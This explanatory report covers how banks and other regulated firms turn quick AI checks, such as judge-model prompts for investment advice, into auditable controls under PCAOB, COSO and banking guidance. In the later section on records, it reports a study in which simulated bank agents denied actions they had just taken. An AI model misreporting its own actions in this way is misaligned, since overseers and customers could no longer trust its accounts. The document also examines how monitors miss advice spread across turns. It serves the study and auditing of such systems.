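# Auditable evaluation controls for AI systems in regulated enterprises

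## How a quick safety check differs from an auditable control

Regulated enterprises such as banks, insurers, drug makers, hospitals and employers run checks on the AI systems they use. A check is any procedure that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for a stated problem. It may be a person reading a sample of transcripts, a filter (a rule or trained classifier that blocks or flags defined kinds of text), or a second AI model that evaluates the first one's answers. An auditor or regulator may later ask for proof that the checks work.

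A quick check rarely comes with that proof, but a control should. A control is a check that the organisation relies on to limit a risk, with a stated objective, an owner, a defined population, set thresholds and retained evidence. The population is all the items, such as conversations, decisions or transactions, that the control must cover in a period. The term comes from accounting, where auditors were testing controls over payments and ledgers long before language models existed. The checks themselves come mostly from machine learning, where people build test sets and report scores. A company can get an excellent score on such a test without having a control.

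### Thirty-eight out of forty

A hypothetical bank has a website assistant, running on a language model, that answers customers' questions about savings, cards and investments but is not allowed to give personal investment advice. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, draws the line for authorised firms at the "personal recommendation". The FCA's *Helping firms provide more support to customers making investment decisions* defines this as a recommendation to an investor or potential investor, about a security or similar product, that the firm presents as suitable for that person or bases on their circumstances. Recommendations made exclusively to the public do not count. A firm may also give its view of the general merits and drawbacks of a course of action when a customer asks, provided it does not imply that the course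 is right for that customer. So the assistant may explain that government bonds usually carry less risk than shares, but it may not tell a customer that, with eight years to go until retirement, they would do well to buy the bank's bond fund.

A developer at the bank has written a judge prompt to catch breaches of this rule. A judge prompt instructs a language model, the judge model, to rule on whether another system's output meets a requirement. *FinGuard* (2026), a study of regulatory breaches in financial conversations with language models, contains a typical one. The judge model receives a customer's query, the assistant's reply and a written definition of the risk, and must answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" and name any category of violation. The bank's prompt works in much the same way. To test it, the developer made up 40 conversations, some containing advice and some not, and compared the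 judge model's ruling on each with a reference label, the verdict that counts as correct when scoring a check. Experts usually set these labels, but here the developer did. The judge model's ruling matched the label in 38 of the 40 conversations.

This result is useful because the two failures show the developer where to look. Perhaps the judge model missed a recommendation phrased as a question, or flagged a plain definition of a bond fund. The developer can revise the wording, rerun the same 40 conversations, and see whether the new version clearly beats the old one or whether a cheaper model does about as well, though a difference of one or two conversations means little. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience of validating AI applications at financial institutions. They accept benchmark scores for comparison and model selection,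 but argue that no bank should approve a system for production on such scores alone. The check becomes a problem when someone reports 38 out of 40 to a risk committee as "95% accurate".

Forty conversations are too few to measure accuracy precisely. Even if they were a random draw from real traffic, the result would fit a true accuracy anywhere from about 83% to 99%, at the 95% confidence level. Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake with different consequences. The miss rate is the share of real violations that the check fails to flag (one minus sensitivity), and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags (one minus specificity). Suppose 20 of the 40 conversations contained advice. The judge model's miss rate would be 10% if both errors were misses and zero if both were false alarms.

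The developer also made up the bank's 40 conversations instead of drawing them at random, and people who make up test cases tend to think of violations they already know how to describe. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, addresses a milder version of this problem in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. Auditors may select particular items to examine, such as suspicious ones, but they cannot project the results to the whole population. Their problem is milder because the items they select at least come from the population, which the bank's conversations did not.

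How much the choice of cases can matter is visible in a close published relative of the bank's check. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Lines*, a team at the asset manager BlackRock, tested judge prompts on synthetic conversations about investments. In some of them the assistant moved openly, turn by turn, towards a recommendation. In others no single turn crossed the line, and the advice emerged only from the whole: the assistant might discuss yield, then credit risk, then diversification, until the customer could infer a strategy. With instructions but no worked examples, the judge model caught these shares of the conversations that contained advice:

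| | Short conversations (5 turns) | Long conversations (10 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice builds up openly | 92% | 75% |
| Advice spread across turns | 54% | 42% |

The same method had a miss rate of 8% or 58%, depending on the conversations. A developer whose test cases were short and blatant would have seen only the 8% figure. The exact rates should not be generalized far beyond this study. A language model set the reference labels without a compliance lawyer, and such labels are probably least reliable where the advice is most scattered, so some of the apparent misses may be labeling errors. Li and colleagues also report no false alarm rate. But the drop in detection is large and in the expected direction.

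Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran into the same problem in a simulated retail bank where language models dealt with customers under rules paraphrased from EU law. In a first pilot, with a short manual and one-turn requests, the models handled between 97.3% and 100% of cases correctly in every set-up. Huyut judged the tasks too easy. The main study used a forty-section manual, calendar dates instead of day counts, and a customer who sent a second message. The same models averaged between 87.3% and 92.1% correct, depending on the set-up.

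The set-up behind the developer's result is also unknown. A language model runs inside a harness, the surrounding code that controls what text the model receives, which tools it can call and whether anything reviews its actions. Huyut ran four models in five harnesses each. One model handled between 82.1% and 93.6% of cases correctly depending on the harness, while another's score barely changed. The effect on the first model was clear, but the test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of significance, so the contrast is suggestive. These were customer-service agents, and a judge model's results may not vary by the same amount, but a judge model also runs in a harness. If the developer kept no record of the model version, settings and input text, the bank may be unable to rebuild the system that scored 38 out of 40.

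And the test stopped at the ruling. On a live site, somebody has to do something with a flagged conversation.

### Turning the check into a control

The bank starts with the objective. "Catch investment advice" is too vague for anyone to judge whether it has been met. "Flag every conversation in which the assistant makes a personal recommendation, by the end of the next working day" is testable. It also settles a question the prototype left open, because it commits the bank to finding these replies after they are sent rather than blocking them before the customer reads them. The bank therefore also needs a way to put things right with the customer. The bank's compliance lawyers should define "personal recommendation". Li and colleagues warn that their own taxonomy of advice is meant for evaluation and is not a legal definition.

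An auditable control also needs an owner, one named person who answers for it and has the authority to change the assistant or switch it off. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) likewise recommends naming one person.

The population needs careful counting, because a check can miss part of it. Suppose the population is every customer conversation on the website and in the app during one quarter, and the assistant's own log shows 60,000. If the judge model ruled on 57,600, it missed 2,400, and the owner has to find out why. Perhaps a software release stopped sending the app's chats to the judge model. Auditors will want the counts to reconcile, since PCAOB rules require them to test whether the information a company gives them is accurate and complete. Coverage is the share of the relevant risks, input types or live traffic that a check or its tests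 reach. Here the check reached 96% of live traffic, but its tests may have reached far less if they contained only short chats in English.

The bank must also decide what counts as one item. With the *FinGuard* prompt, a model judges a single reply to a single query. When advice builds up over ten turns, a single reply is the wrong unit, and the bank's judge model should read the whole conversation.

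An acceptance criterion is a performance threshold that the bank sets before testing and that the check must meet before anyone may use it. For example, the bank might require a miss rate and a false alarm rate of at most 5% each. It should set these limits before testing because almost any result looks tolerable to a team that has already built the check. Huyut provides a decent example of this practice. Huyut recorded the hypotheses, outcomes and statistical tests in a digitally fingerprinted file before the first run. When the pilot proved too easy and the tasks had to change, Huyut documented the change before the main study began.

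The check then needs a test set that the developer has never seen. The original 40 no longer qualify, because the developer has been adjusting the prompt to suit them. Someone else draws conversations from real traffic, and two compliance specialists label each one separately and then settle their disagreements. If personal recommendations are rare, a random draw will contain hardly any, so the bank must add difficult cases and report them separately from the random ones. *FinGuard* includes a second prompt that could help, for generating requests that look compliant but break the rules. Payzun and colleagues point out, however, that institutions often have little historical data and no settled view of acceptable behaviour, that expert labels are expensive, and that synthetic cases can introduce their own biases.

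The bank can then use the test set to measure error rates. It reports the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, with intervals, for each main type of conversation, because an average over many easy chats can hide poor results on the hard ones. It also runs the same conversations more than once, because reliability depends on both the accuracy of a check's verdicts and their consistency under the same conditions. A check can be good on one measure and poor on the other. For example, a judge model that passes the same veiled recommendation every time is consistent but inaccurate.

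False alarms start to cost money when the bank has to handle exceptions. Suppose 1% of the 60,000 conversations, or 600, contain a personal recommendation, and the judge model only just meets the bank's criterion on both counts. It flags 570 of the 600 and misses 30. It also flags 5% of the other 59,400, which makes 2,970 false alarms. Reviewers then face 3,540 flagged conversations in the quarter, about one in six of which is a real breach. The bank has to specify who reads them, how quickly, what the customer is told afterwards, and what happens when the judge model returns no verdict. Sending reviewers only the cases where the judge model is unsure would reduce their work, but it could let through the cases the bank most needs to see. Li and colleagues found that their judge model was often highly confident about scattered advice even when it was wrong.

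Change control is the bank's procedure for recording, approving and, where needed, retesting changes. It should cover the prompt, the judge model's version and the threshold for a flag. It should also cover the assistant, because a new one may phrase its advice in ways the judge model has not encountered. Payzun and colleagues would treat each such replacement as a controlled change and rerun three sets of cases: those the system used to get right, its known failures, and high-risk scenarios. The developer's two failures from the first afternoon should stay permanently among the known failures.

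Last, for every ruling, the bank records the conversation, the prompt and model versions, the settings, the verdict, and the reviewer's decision. What to keep depends on what the assistant can do. In Huyut's simulated bank, 26% of the episodes with a violation included a message in which the agent denied an action it had just taken. Typically, the agent processed a customer's late withdrawal from a loan agreement, then wrote that it could not do so because the period had expired. A reviewer who saw only the transcript would have marked this as a correct refusal. The figure comes from an exploratory analysis that relied on two judge models, with a human check of 100 episodes, and a scripted second message from the customer may have prompted some of the denials. A transcript may be enough for the advice rule, because the assistant would break that rule in what it writes. If the bank ever lets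 the assistant place orders, it will also need a log of the assistant's actions.

| | Prototype | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | "Catch investment advice" | Flag every conversation with a personal recommendation by the end of the next working day |
| Owner | Whoever wrote the prompt | A named manager with power to switch the assistant off |
| Population | Undefined | Every customer conversation in the quarter, with counts that reconcile |
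| Acceptance criterion | None | Miss rate and false alarm rate of at most 5% each, fixed before testing |
| Test cases | 40 invented conversations, reused as the prompt changed | Real and deliberately difficult conversations that the developer has not seen |
| Reference labels | The developer's opinion | Two compliance specialists, with disagreements settled |
| Result | 38 of 40 correct | Separate error rates with intervals, by type of conversation, and a repeat run |
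| Flagged conversations | Nothing happens | A reviewer, a deadline and a decision on file |
| Changes | The developer edits at will | Approval and a retest |
| Records | Perhaps a spreadsheet | Conversation, versions, settings, verdict and reviewer's decision for each ruling |

### Design, operation and reperformance

An auditor will assess the finished control's design and operation separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if it ran as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it did run as described throughout the period. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, makes this distinction. The standard doesn't cover controls over investment advice, but the ideas apply to them well enough.

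The bank's control could fail in design or in operation. If the judge model sees only the assistant's last reply, it can run without interruption all year and still miss advice that builds up over ten turns, which is a design failure. If the design is sound but the app's chats stop reaching the judge model in March, the control has failed in operation, even if it tested well in January. The prototype provides a little evidence about design but none about operation, because it has never been in use.

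The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence each ordinarily yields. Asking staff about the control ranks lowest and is never enough on its own to conclude that the control works. Watching the control in action and inspecting documents rank higher. The highest-ranked method is reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats the control on the same items to see whether the result is the same. For the bank, this could mean taking 60 conversations from the quarter, running the recorded prompt on the recorded model version, and comparing the new verdicts with those on file. The auditor can do this only if the bank kept the records and still has access to the model. Under the standard, a control can count as effective despite some deviations.

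### Developers, risk function and internal audit

In practice, the bank divides this work among three groups, under an arrangement known as the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for internal auditors, publishes the model as one of its *Statements of Position* and issued a new version on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the division: management and operational staff own the risk and run the controls; specialist risk functions supply expertise, monitoring and challenge; and internal audit gives independent assurance to the board and takes no management decisions.

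At the bank, the developers and the control's owner belong to the first group. They write the prompt, run it and deal with what it flags. The risk function agrees on the acceptance criterion, has the test set built without the developers seeing it, and can refuse to approve the result. Internal audit checks whether the risk function's testing was rigorous and whether everyone followed the procedure. It may repeat a sample of the tests to find out, but it does not routinely retest the judge prompt in full.

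US bank supervisors describe much the same split for ordinary statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. The last condition is easy to forget. A validator who spots the scattered-advice problem and cannot hold up the launch has provided a memo. The guidance is less attached to organisation charts than one might expect, and holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review more than on the structure of the risk function. A small firm might therefore manage with a competent colleague from another team. (The guidance expressly leaves generative AI outside its scope, so for a judge prompt it serves as an analogy.)

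### When a prototype is enough

Most quick checks should stay as they are. A developer may try thirty judge prompts in a month, and it would be absurd to give each one an owner, an expert-labelled test set and an approval process. Under the PCAOB standard, even auditors of financial controls may skip redundant controls and those whose failure would pose no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. Similarly, the Federal Reserve accepts that for models a bank deems immaterial, the bank need only identify them, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material.

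Formal controls also slow improvement, which can be very fast early on. When Li and colleagues added six worked examples to the prompt, chosen for being most similar to the conversation under review, the judge model caught 84% of long conversations with scattered advice, up from 42%. A developer with a prototype can try that in an afternoon. Under change control, the same edit needs an approval and a retest, so a bank that imposes change control too early may well end up with a well-documented check that misses more than half of the cases it is meant to catch.

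There is little published evidence on what a check costs to run. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) found that none of 18 sources on fraud and investigation, a neighbouring field, gave a dollar cost per decision or a clean figure for the time each decision takes. None reported calibration either (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Gabani notes that a more targeted search might have found more. In Huyut's simulation, however, adding a reviewer (the same model, reading each proposed action and message) cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of episodes and used about 1.8 times as many input tokens, the units of text by which providers commonly charge.

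Whether the expense is worth it depends mostly on how much the bank relies on the judge model. While compliance officers still read every conversation and use the model only to sort their queue, a miss just delays their review, and the prototype is probably good enough. Once the bank lets them skip the conversations that the model passes, nobody checks those conversations for misses.

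## What financial auditors need before they rely on an automated check

Financial auditors have long had to decide when they can trust a check that nobody repeats. In the United States, the auditor of a large listed company generally gives one opinion on the financial statements and another, under AS 2201, on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of those statements. The second opinion is as of a single date, and one material weakness makes it adverse. The PCAOB defines a material weakness as a deficiency, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting past the company's controls.

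The bank's advice check falls outside this regime. Suppose instead that a manufacturer uses a judge model to check every journal entry (the record of a transaction in the company's books) against the invoice or contract behind it and decide whether the document supports the entry. The accountants look only at the entries the model rejects.

### Testing the control directly

Suppose the auditor examines 80 of the manufacturer's entries and finds them all correct. Under paragraph B9 of the PCAOB's standard, the auditor must still test the judge model directly, because an auditor cannot infer that a control works from finding no misstatements in the figures. The manufacturer's clerks may have made so few errors that the model had almost nothing to catch, and a model that answered "supported" to every entry would have produced the same result.

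If the auditor finds a material misstatement that the company's controls would not have detected, it is an indicator of a material weakness. The PCAOB also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. Finding no misstatements should still inform the auditor's view of the risk, and therefore how much testing to do. But the company can't defend a weak control on the grounds that nothing has gone wrong yet, because the severity of a deficiency depends on the misstatements the control could miss.

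An auditor needs more direct evidence for a control that carries more risk. Automation generally lowers the risk, provided the surrounding IT controls work, while complexity and the need for significant judgment raise it. A judge model is hard to place because it is automated but, unlike a program that calculates interest, exercises judgment on every entry. An auditor should probably treat it more like a junior reviewer than a calculator.

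An auditor who tests a control in September for a December year-end has to decide what further evidence the remaining months require. If the risk is low, asking staff whether anything has changed might be enough, but staff may not know about changes to a model that runs on a vendor's computers.

In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on "technology-assisted analysis", which is auditors' use of software to analyse electronic records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve PCAOB standards, published the board's explanation in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). A tool can now compare every quantity invoiced with every quantity shipped, and some commenters asked whether a run over the whole population that flags nothing is sufficient evidence. The board replied that the answer depends on the facts, and that the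 auditor may also need other evidence, such as a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts that came from outside the company.

An auditor who investigates items flagged in such a test should determine whether they indicate misstatements or deficiencies in the company's controls. An auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes should achieve both. So a matching run that confirms the manufacturer's figures would not also count as a test of the judge model unless it showed that the model worked as intended. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They concern the auditor's tools and do not specifically address artificial intelligence, so they do not establish how to test a company's judge model.

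### Benchmarking

Auditors normally gather new evidence about a control each year. In paragraphs B28 to B33, the PCAOB allows a shortcut, called "benchmarking", for entirely automated controls. This is unrelated to the benchmark tests that developers use to compare language models.

If an auditor tests a program that calculates interest income in the first year and finds that it calculates correctly, that test establishes a baseline. Programs generally don't make mistakes from tiredness or carelessness as people do, so the test is still good evidence the next year if nothing relevant has changed.

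In the second year, the auditor looks for changes. The company's general IT controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. The auditor must also verify that the program hasn't changed, perhaps from a reliable report of the dates on which the company compiled the software now in use. The program may also depend on a table of interest rates, which somebody could corrupt without touching the code. If the general controls are effective, the program is unchanged and the table is intact, the auditor may conclude that the automated control still works without repeating the previous year's tests of its operation.

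The auditor should re-establish the baseline after a period that depends on the circumstances, including changes in the business. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts. If the company starts posting negative amounts (credits) to the account, the control is no longer effective, even though its code has not changed.

The manufacturer's judge model fares much worse than the interest program:

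| What the auditor needs | Interest program on the company's servers | Judge model hosted by a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| An entirely automated control | Yes | Only up to the verdict, since accountants handle rejected entries |
| Effective general IT controls that the auditor keeps testing | The auditor can test them at the company | Many of them are at the vendor |
| An unchanged program | Compilation dates can show this | The company can check its own prompt, but usually not the model |
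| Intact data and parameters | The rate table | The company's settings and reference documents, plus anything the vendor adds |
| No relevant change in the business | No negative amounts, for instance | No unfamiliar suppliers, languages or invoice formats |

A check that relies on an AI model most clearly fails the benchmarking condition that the program be unchanged. COSO warns that models and their configurations can change rapidly, sometimes without visible notice. The vendor may keep the same product name while replacing the underlying system. The check also fails the condition on general IT controls unless the auditor can get evidence from the vendor. And a judge model may return different verdicts on the same entry, which weakens the premise of benchmarking.

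The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when program changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor does not let customers see or modify the source code. When software is installed on a company's own machines, locking the customer out removes a likely source of changes. The manufacturer cannot modify the judge model either, but the vendor hosts that model and can still change it, and the manufacturer's lack of access makes those changes harder to notice.

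The vendor could fix some of these problems by committing in its contract to a fixed version and to advance notice of any replacement. Or the manufacturer could run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own servers and compare the file's digital fingerprint with last year's. This would come much closer to meeting the PCAOB's conditions, though new kinds of invoice could still make the old test irrelevant. If benchmarking remains unavailable, the auditor can test the judge model again. This takes more audit work, but the manufacturer can still use the control.

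The benchmarking paragraphs in AS 2201 still read as they did in *Appendix B* to Auditing Standard No. 5, the version the PCAOB adopted in 2007. Amendments to the standard that take effect on 15 December 2026 will not change them. According to the PCAOB's *A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024), the amendments adjust some wording on audit planning in paragraph .09 and add a paragraph .99 about deficiencies in the audit itself that come to light after the auditor has reported. The auditor should then follow *AS 2901*, unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report. An auditor who lacked sufficient evidence should obtain more or, failing that, act to prevent further reliance on the report. An auditor who had benchmarked a judge model, and then learned that the vendor had replaced it in July, could well lack sufficient evidence.

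These changes accompany QC 1000, a new quality-control standard for audit firms. In September, the PCAOB (2026) eased several of the standard's requirements without moving the date. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC gave final approval on 2 November.

### Reports on a supplier's controls

When a supplier's services form part of a company's financial reporting, the company's auditor also needs evidence about the supplier's controls. Visiting every supplier would be impractical, so suppliers often hire their own auditor and give customers the auditor's report.

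Suppose the judge model's vendor requires every new version to pass a fixed set of tests before release. A report that covers design only describes this rule and how it fits the vendor's objectives, so the vendor could receive a clean report even if its engineers skipped every test that year. For a report that also covers operation, the vendor's auditor examines whether staff followed the rule during a stated period, perhaps by choosing 25 releases and looking for the test records. The report then includes the auditor's tests, their results and an opinion on whether the control operated effectively in that period. According to the PCAOB, a report without those elements provides no evidence of operating effectiveness.

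Even the fuller report may cover the vendor's data centres and billing system but not its model releases. If the report covers the period to 30 September and the manufacturer's year ends on 31 December, the auditor should ask management what has changed since September. The auditor may need more evidence if the gap is long or the service is important. The vendor's controls may also work only if customers have certain controls of their own, such as restricting who can edit the prompt, and the auditor then has to evaluate whether the manufacturer has them. The PCAOB bars auditors from referring to the vendor's report in their opinion on internal control.

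A more basic limitation is that even good evidence that the vendor tests its releases is weak evidence that a judge model can tell whether a freight invoice supports this manufacturer's entry. The PCAOB also allows the auditor to test the customer's own controls over the supplier, such as the customer's independent re-performance of selected items. The manufacturer's accountants could recheck a monthly random sample of the entries the model passed, and the auditor could test that procedure. This is probably better evidence for a judge model, and it is available even if the vendor discloses almost nothing. However, a bad update could go unnoticed until the next monthly sample.

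### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private initiative of five accounting, finance and auditing associations, publishes a general framework for internal control. COSO's 2026 paper applies that framework to generative AI. The paper is non-binding guidance. COSO describes it as general information and cautions that regulators may take a different view. An auditor who uses it still has to meet AS 2201.

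COSO says controls should treat generative AI's outputs as claims that need validation, because the technology is probabilistic and its outputs can be wrong even when they sound confident. The judge model's verdict that an invoice supports an entry is one such claim. How much evidence the company needs for that verdict depends on whether the company relies on it. COSO defines reliance as management depending on an AI system's outputs as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works in operation.

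COSO gives an example close to the manufacturer's control, in which an AI system matches journal entries to supporting documents. Management is relying on the AI if it approves the posting based on the AI output alone. If the system only suggests matches, and the control's owner repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the review, COSO classes this as non-reliance and accepts proportionately less evidence.

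Including "a sample" seems too generous. If the owner repeats 50 of 5,000 matches, that may well be a good test of the AI's work, but the company still depends on the AI for the other 4,950. An auditor could better justify treating this as reliance on the AI, with the sample as part of the evidence supporting that reliance.

When an automated check is relied on, COSO expects the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. For high-impact processes, it also recommends an AI "bill of materials" detailed enough to support an audit or investigation, for example with logs of prompts and outputs. COSO says the goal is "traceability, not paperwork", and does not want companies to record everything.

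It then lists five ways of validating an AI system, which companies can combine according to the risk:

- **Human review**, which ranges from repeating all of the AI's work to sampling exceptions according to risk.
- **Performance testing** on a test population, including unusual cases.
- **Multi-model validation**, which compares the outputs with those of independent models or a deterministic algorithm.
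- **Data analytics monitoring** for anomalies and drift, a gradual change in performance.
- **Third-party validation** by an independent reviewer or certifier.

These methods differ in how well they find misses. A reviewer who samples only the manufacturer's exceptions, which are the entries that the judge model rejected, will find false alarms but not the bad entries that the model passed. Monitoring could also miss those entries, since a model that has accepted the same kind of bad invoice from its first day will show no drift. A second model may miss the same entries as the first. The closest equivalents of the direct test in B9 are performance tests that include deliberately mismatched documents and human re-performance of entries that the model passed.

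### Automatic posting, from threshold to sampling

COSO's most useful example is reconciliation, which means matching two sets of records that should agree. An AI agent proposes matches. It posts a match to the books automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the item triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. COSO gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

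The company decides that at most 0.5% of automatic postings may be wrong. It then runs the agent on 2,000 past items for which accountants have established the correct match:

| Confidence threshold | Posted automatically | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 1,200 | 3 | 0.25% |

The company chooses 0.95, although three errors in 1,200 don't prove that the true rate is below 0.5%. In a month with 20,000 items, the agent posts about 12,000, gets around 30 of them wrong, and leaves 8,000 for people. COSO also advises companies to separate the people who configure such a system from those who review its work, to lock the settings, and to occasionally repeat some reconciliations by hand.

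Six months later, the finance team wants a shorter review queue and asks for a threshold of 0.90, which would spare it 3,000 reviews a month. In COSO's example, a change like this requires approval by more than one party, logged evidence, and later sampling to confirm accuracy. The approvers should refuse, because the original test found an error rate of 1% at 0.90, twice the limit. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of such systems, and long queues are a likely cause.

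If the approvers approve the change anyway, the choice of sample matters a good deal, and COSO does not specify it. Of the 15 errors in the original test, 12 were among the 300 items with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, so about 4% of the newly automated postings would be wrong. A random sample of 100 from all automatic postings would contain no errors about 37% of the time, and the company might then conclude that the change was harmless. A random sample of 100 from only the newly automated postings would contain no errors less than 2% of the time.

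Even if the threshold stays at 0.95, more bad matches will clear it if a vendor's update makes the model more confident about everything, and the company's change log will have no entry for the update. COSO therefore adds regular monitoring for changes in the model's behaviour. In another of its illustrations, a legal team found through quarterly monitoring that a vendor's update to text-recognition software had made a contract-reading tool less accurate. The team went back to the old version within 24 hours, but the tool might have been misreading contracts for weeks or months beforehand. Customers of a hosted model may not have an old version to go back to.

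Parameters, like the rate table in the PCAOB's benchmarking example, can also cause errors. COSO describes a reconciliation system in which a misconfigured currency conversion turned multiple matches into exceptions and delayed the month-end close by two days. The company then began validating currency rates automatically every morning.

### What counts as a control failure

COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change. Organisations would rely less on a single pass-or-fail indicator and set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and the pace of model changes. A failure would then be a breach of these tolerances.

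If the managers who answer for a control also choose its measures and limits, they could avoid reporting a failure by widening a limit after a bad quarter. A long list of measures also makes it easier to focus on the good results. COSO does not specify whether breaching one tolerance means the control has failed, or who should decide.

Pass or fail is a poor description of a probabilistic system. The posting agent makes about 30 mistakes in a normal month. If every mistake is a control failure, the control fails every month, and the result doesn't distinguish a normal month from a bad one. To detect a rise from 30 mistakes to 150, the company needs a limit somewhere between the two. Auditors don't expect perfection from human controls either, and AS 2201 already allows for some deviations.

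The case for tolerances is convincing for individual errors, but in financial reporting management does not have the final say on the limits. Under AS 2201, the auditor evaluates how likely a misstatement is to go undetected and how large it could be, whatever error rate management has approved. A tolerance expressed as a percentage of items can be badly misleading about size, because thirty wrong postings of $200 each are trivial but a single one of $40 million may not be. The auditor should also consider whether minor deficiencies affecting the same account add up to a material weakness, so a company could be just inside every limit and still have one.

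The objection is stronger outside financial reporting. No auditor's materiality threshold applies to bad investment advice, so the bank's 5% limit on misses may be the only limit. It would do little to constrain the developers if they could raise it on their own.

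## What banking, medicines and EU AI rules ask of a check

The main rules for banking, medicines manufacturing and high-risk AI in the EU cover how a company sets its limit, who tests against it and which records it keeps. They do not set the number themselves, which a regulator could do to stop a bank's developers from raising their own 5% limit. The US banking text is guidance, the medicines text is much more specific but still a draft, and the EU's AI Act is binding law, though its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

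### US banking after SR 11-7

US banks tested their statistical models under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. This revised guidance calls for "effective challenge".

The new text contains far fewer instructions. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, lists what the agencies dropped. The old letter called for banks to review every model at least once a year and for the board or its delegates to review model policies annually. It also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations. A bank now decides how often to validate, and its validators need only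 "sufficient independence". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

Validation still consists of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine a model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the developer's own tests. For models too complicated to check against a theory, the Federal Reserve suggests interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. Validators assessing the conceptual soundness of the bank's advice check should notice that the judge model sees only the assistant's last reply.

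Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened. If a credit model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 4% do, the bank has found a problem without relying on anyone's opinion. Judge models can rarely be checked this way because, apart from the occasional complaint, no later event shows that a conversation contained a personal recommendation. The bank therefore needs specialists to label a sample of conversations, including ones the model passed. When results stay outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the agencies say it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. They do not say that the bank must set those thresholds before testing, which is a serious omission if developers might move them after seeing the results.

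Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well when products, customers and markets change. Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies accept that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before validating it. In that case, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

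A bank that buys a model may never see the code, data or method behind it. The agencies acknowledge this but still describe it as sound practice to understand the vendor's design and development data, and to keep checking that the model is accurate and fit for purpose. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the old letter also expected contingency plans for vendor disruptions, which the new one does not explicitly require. The treatment of suppliers may change again, since regulators have separately proposed guidance on third-party risk. In November they extended the comment period for that proposal, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

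None of this is enforceable. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism"; SR 11-7 contained no such promise. According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner should not criticise a bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, but could act if an untested credit model led the bank into reckless lending. In August the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint final rule on unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC (2026) described its accompanying measures as focusing supervisors on the most significant risks and violations, so a badly tested check on a minor product would probably attract little attention.

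### The generative AI exclusion

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Fixed rules with no such theory behind them do not count. Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The status of the bank's advice check therefore depends on how the bank builds it:

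| Version of the check | Position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| A list of forbidden phrases | Not a model, because it only applies fixed rules |
| A trained classifier that gives each conversation a risk score | Probably a model, and within scope |
| A judge model | Out of scope, because it is generative AI |

Oddly, if a bank replaces its classifier with a judge model, the guidance no longer covers the check, even though the check has become harder to validate.

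*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for any fixed framework, and that banks' existing obligations still apply. It says most commentators instead took the exclusion as a sign that regulators were stepping back.

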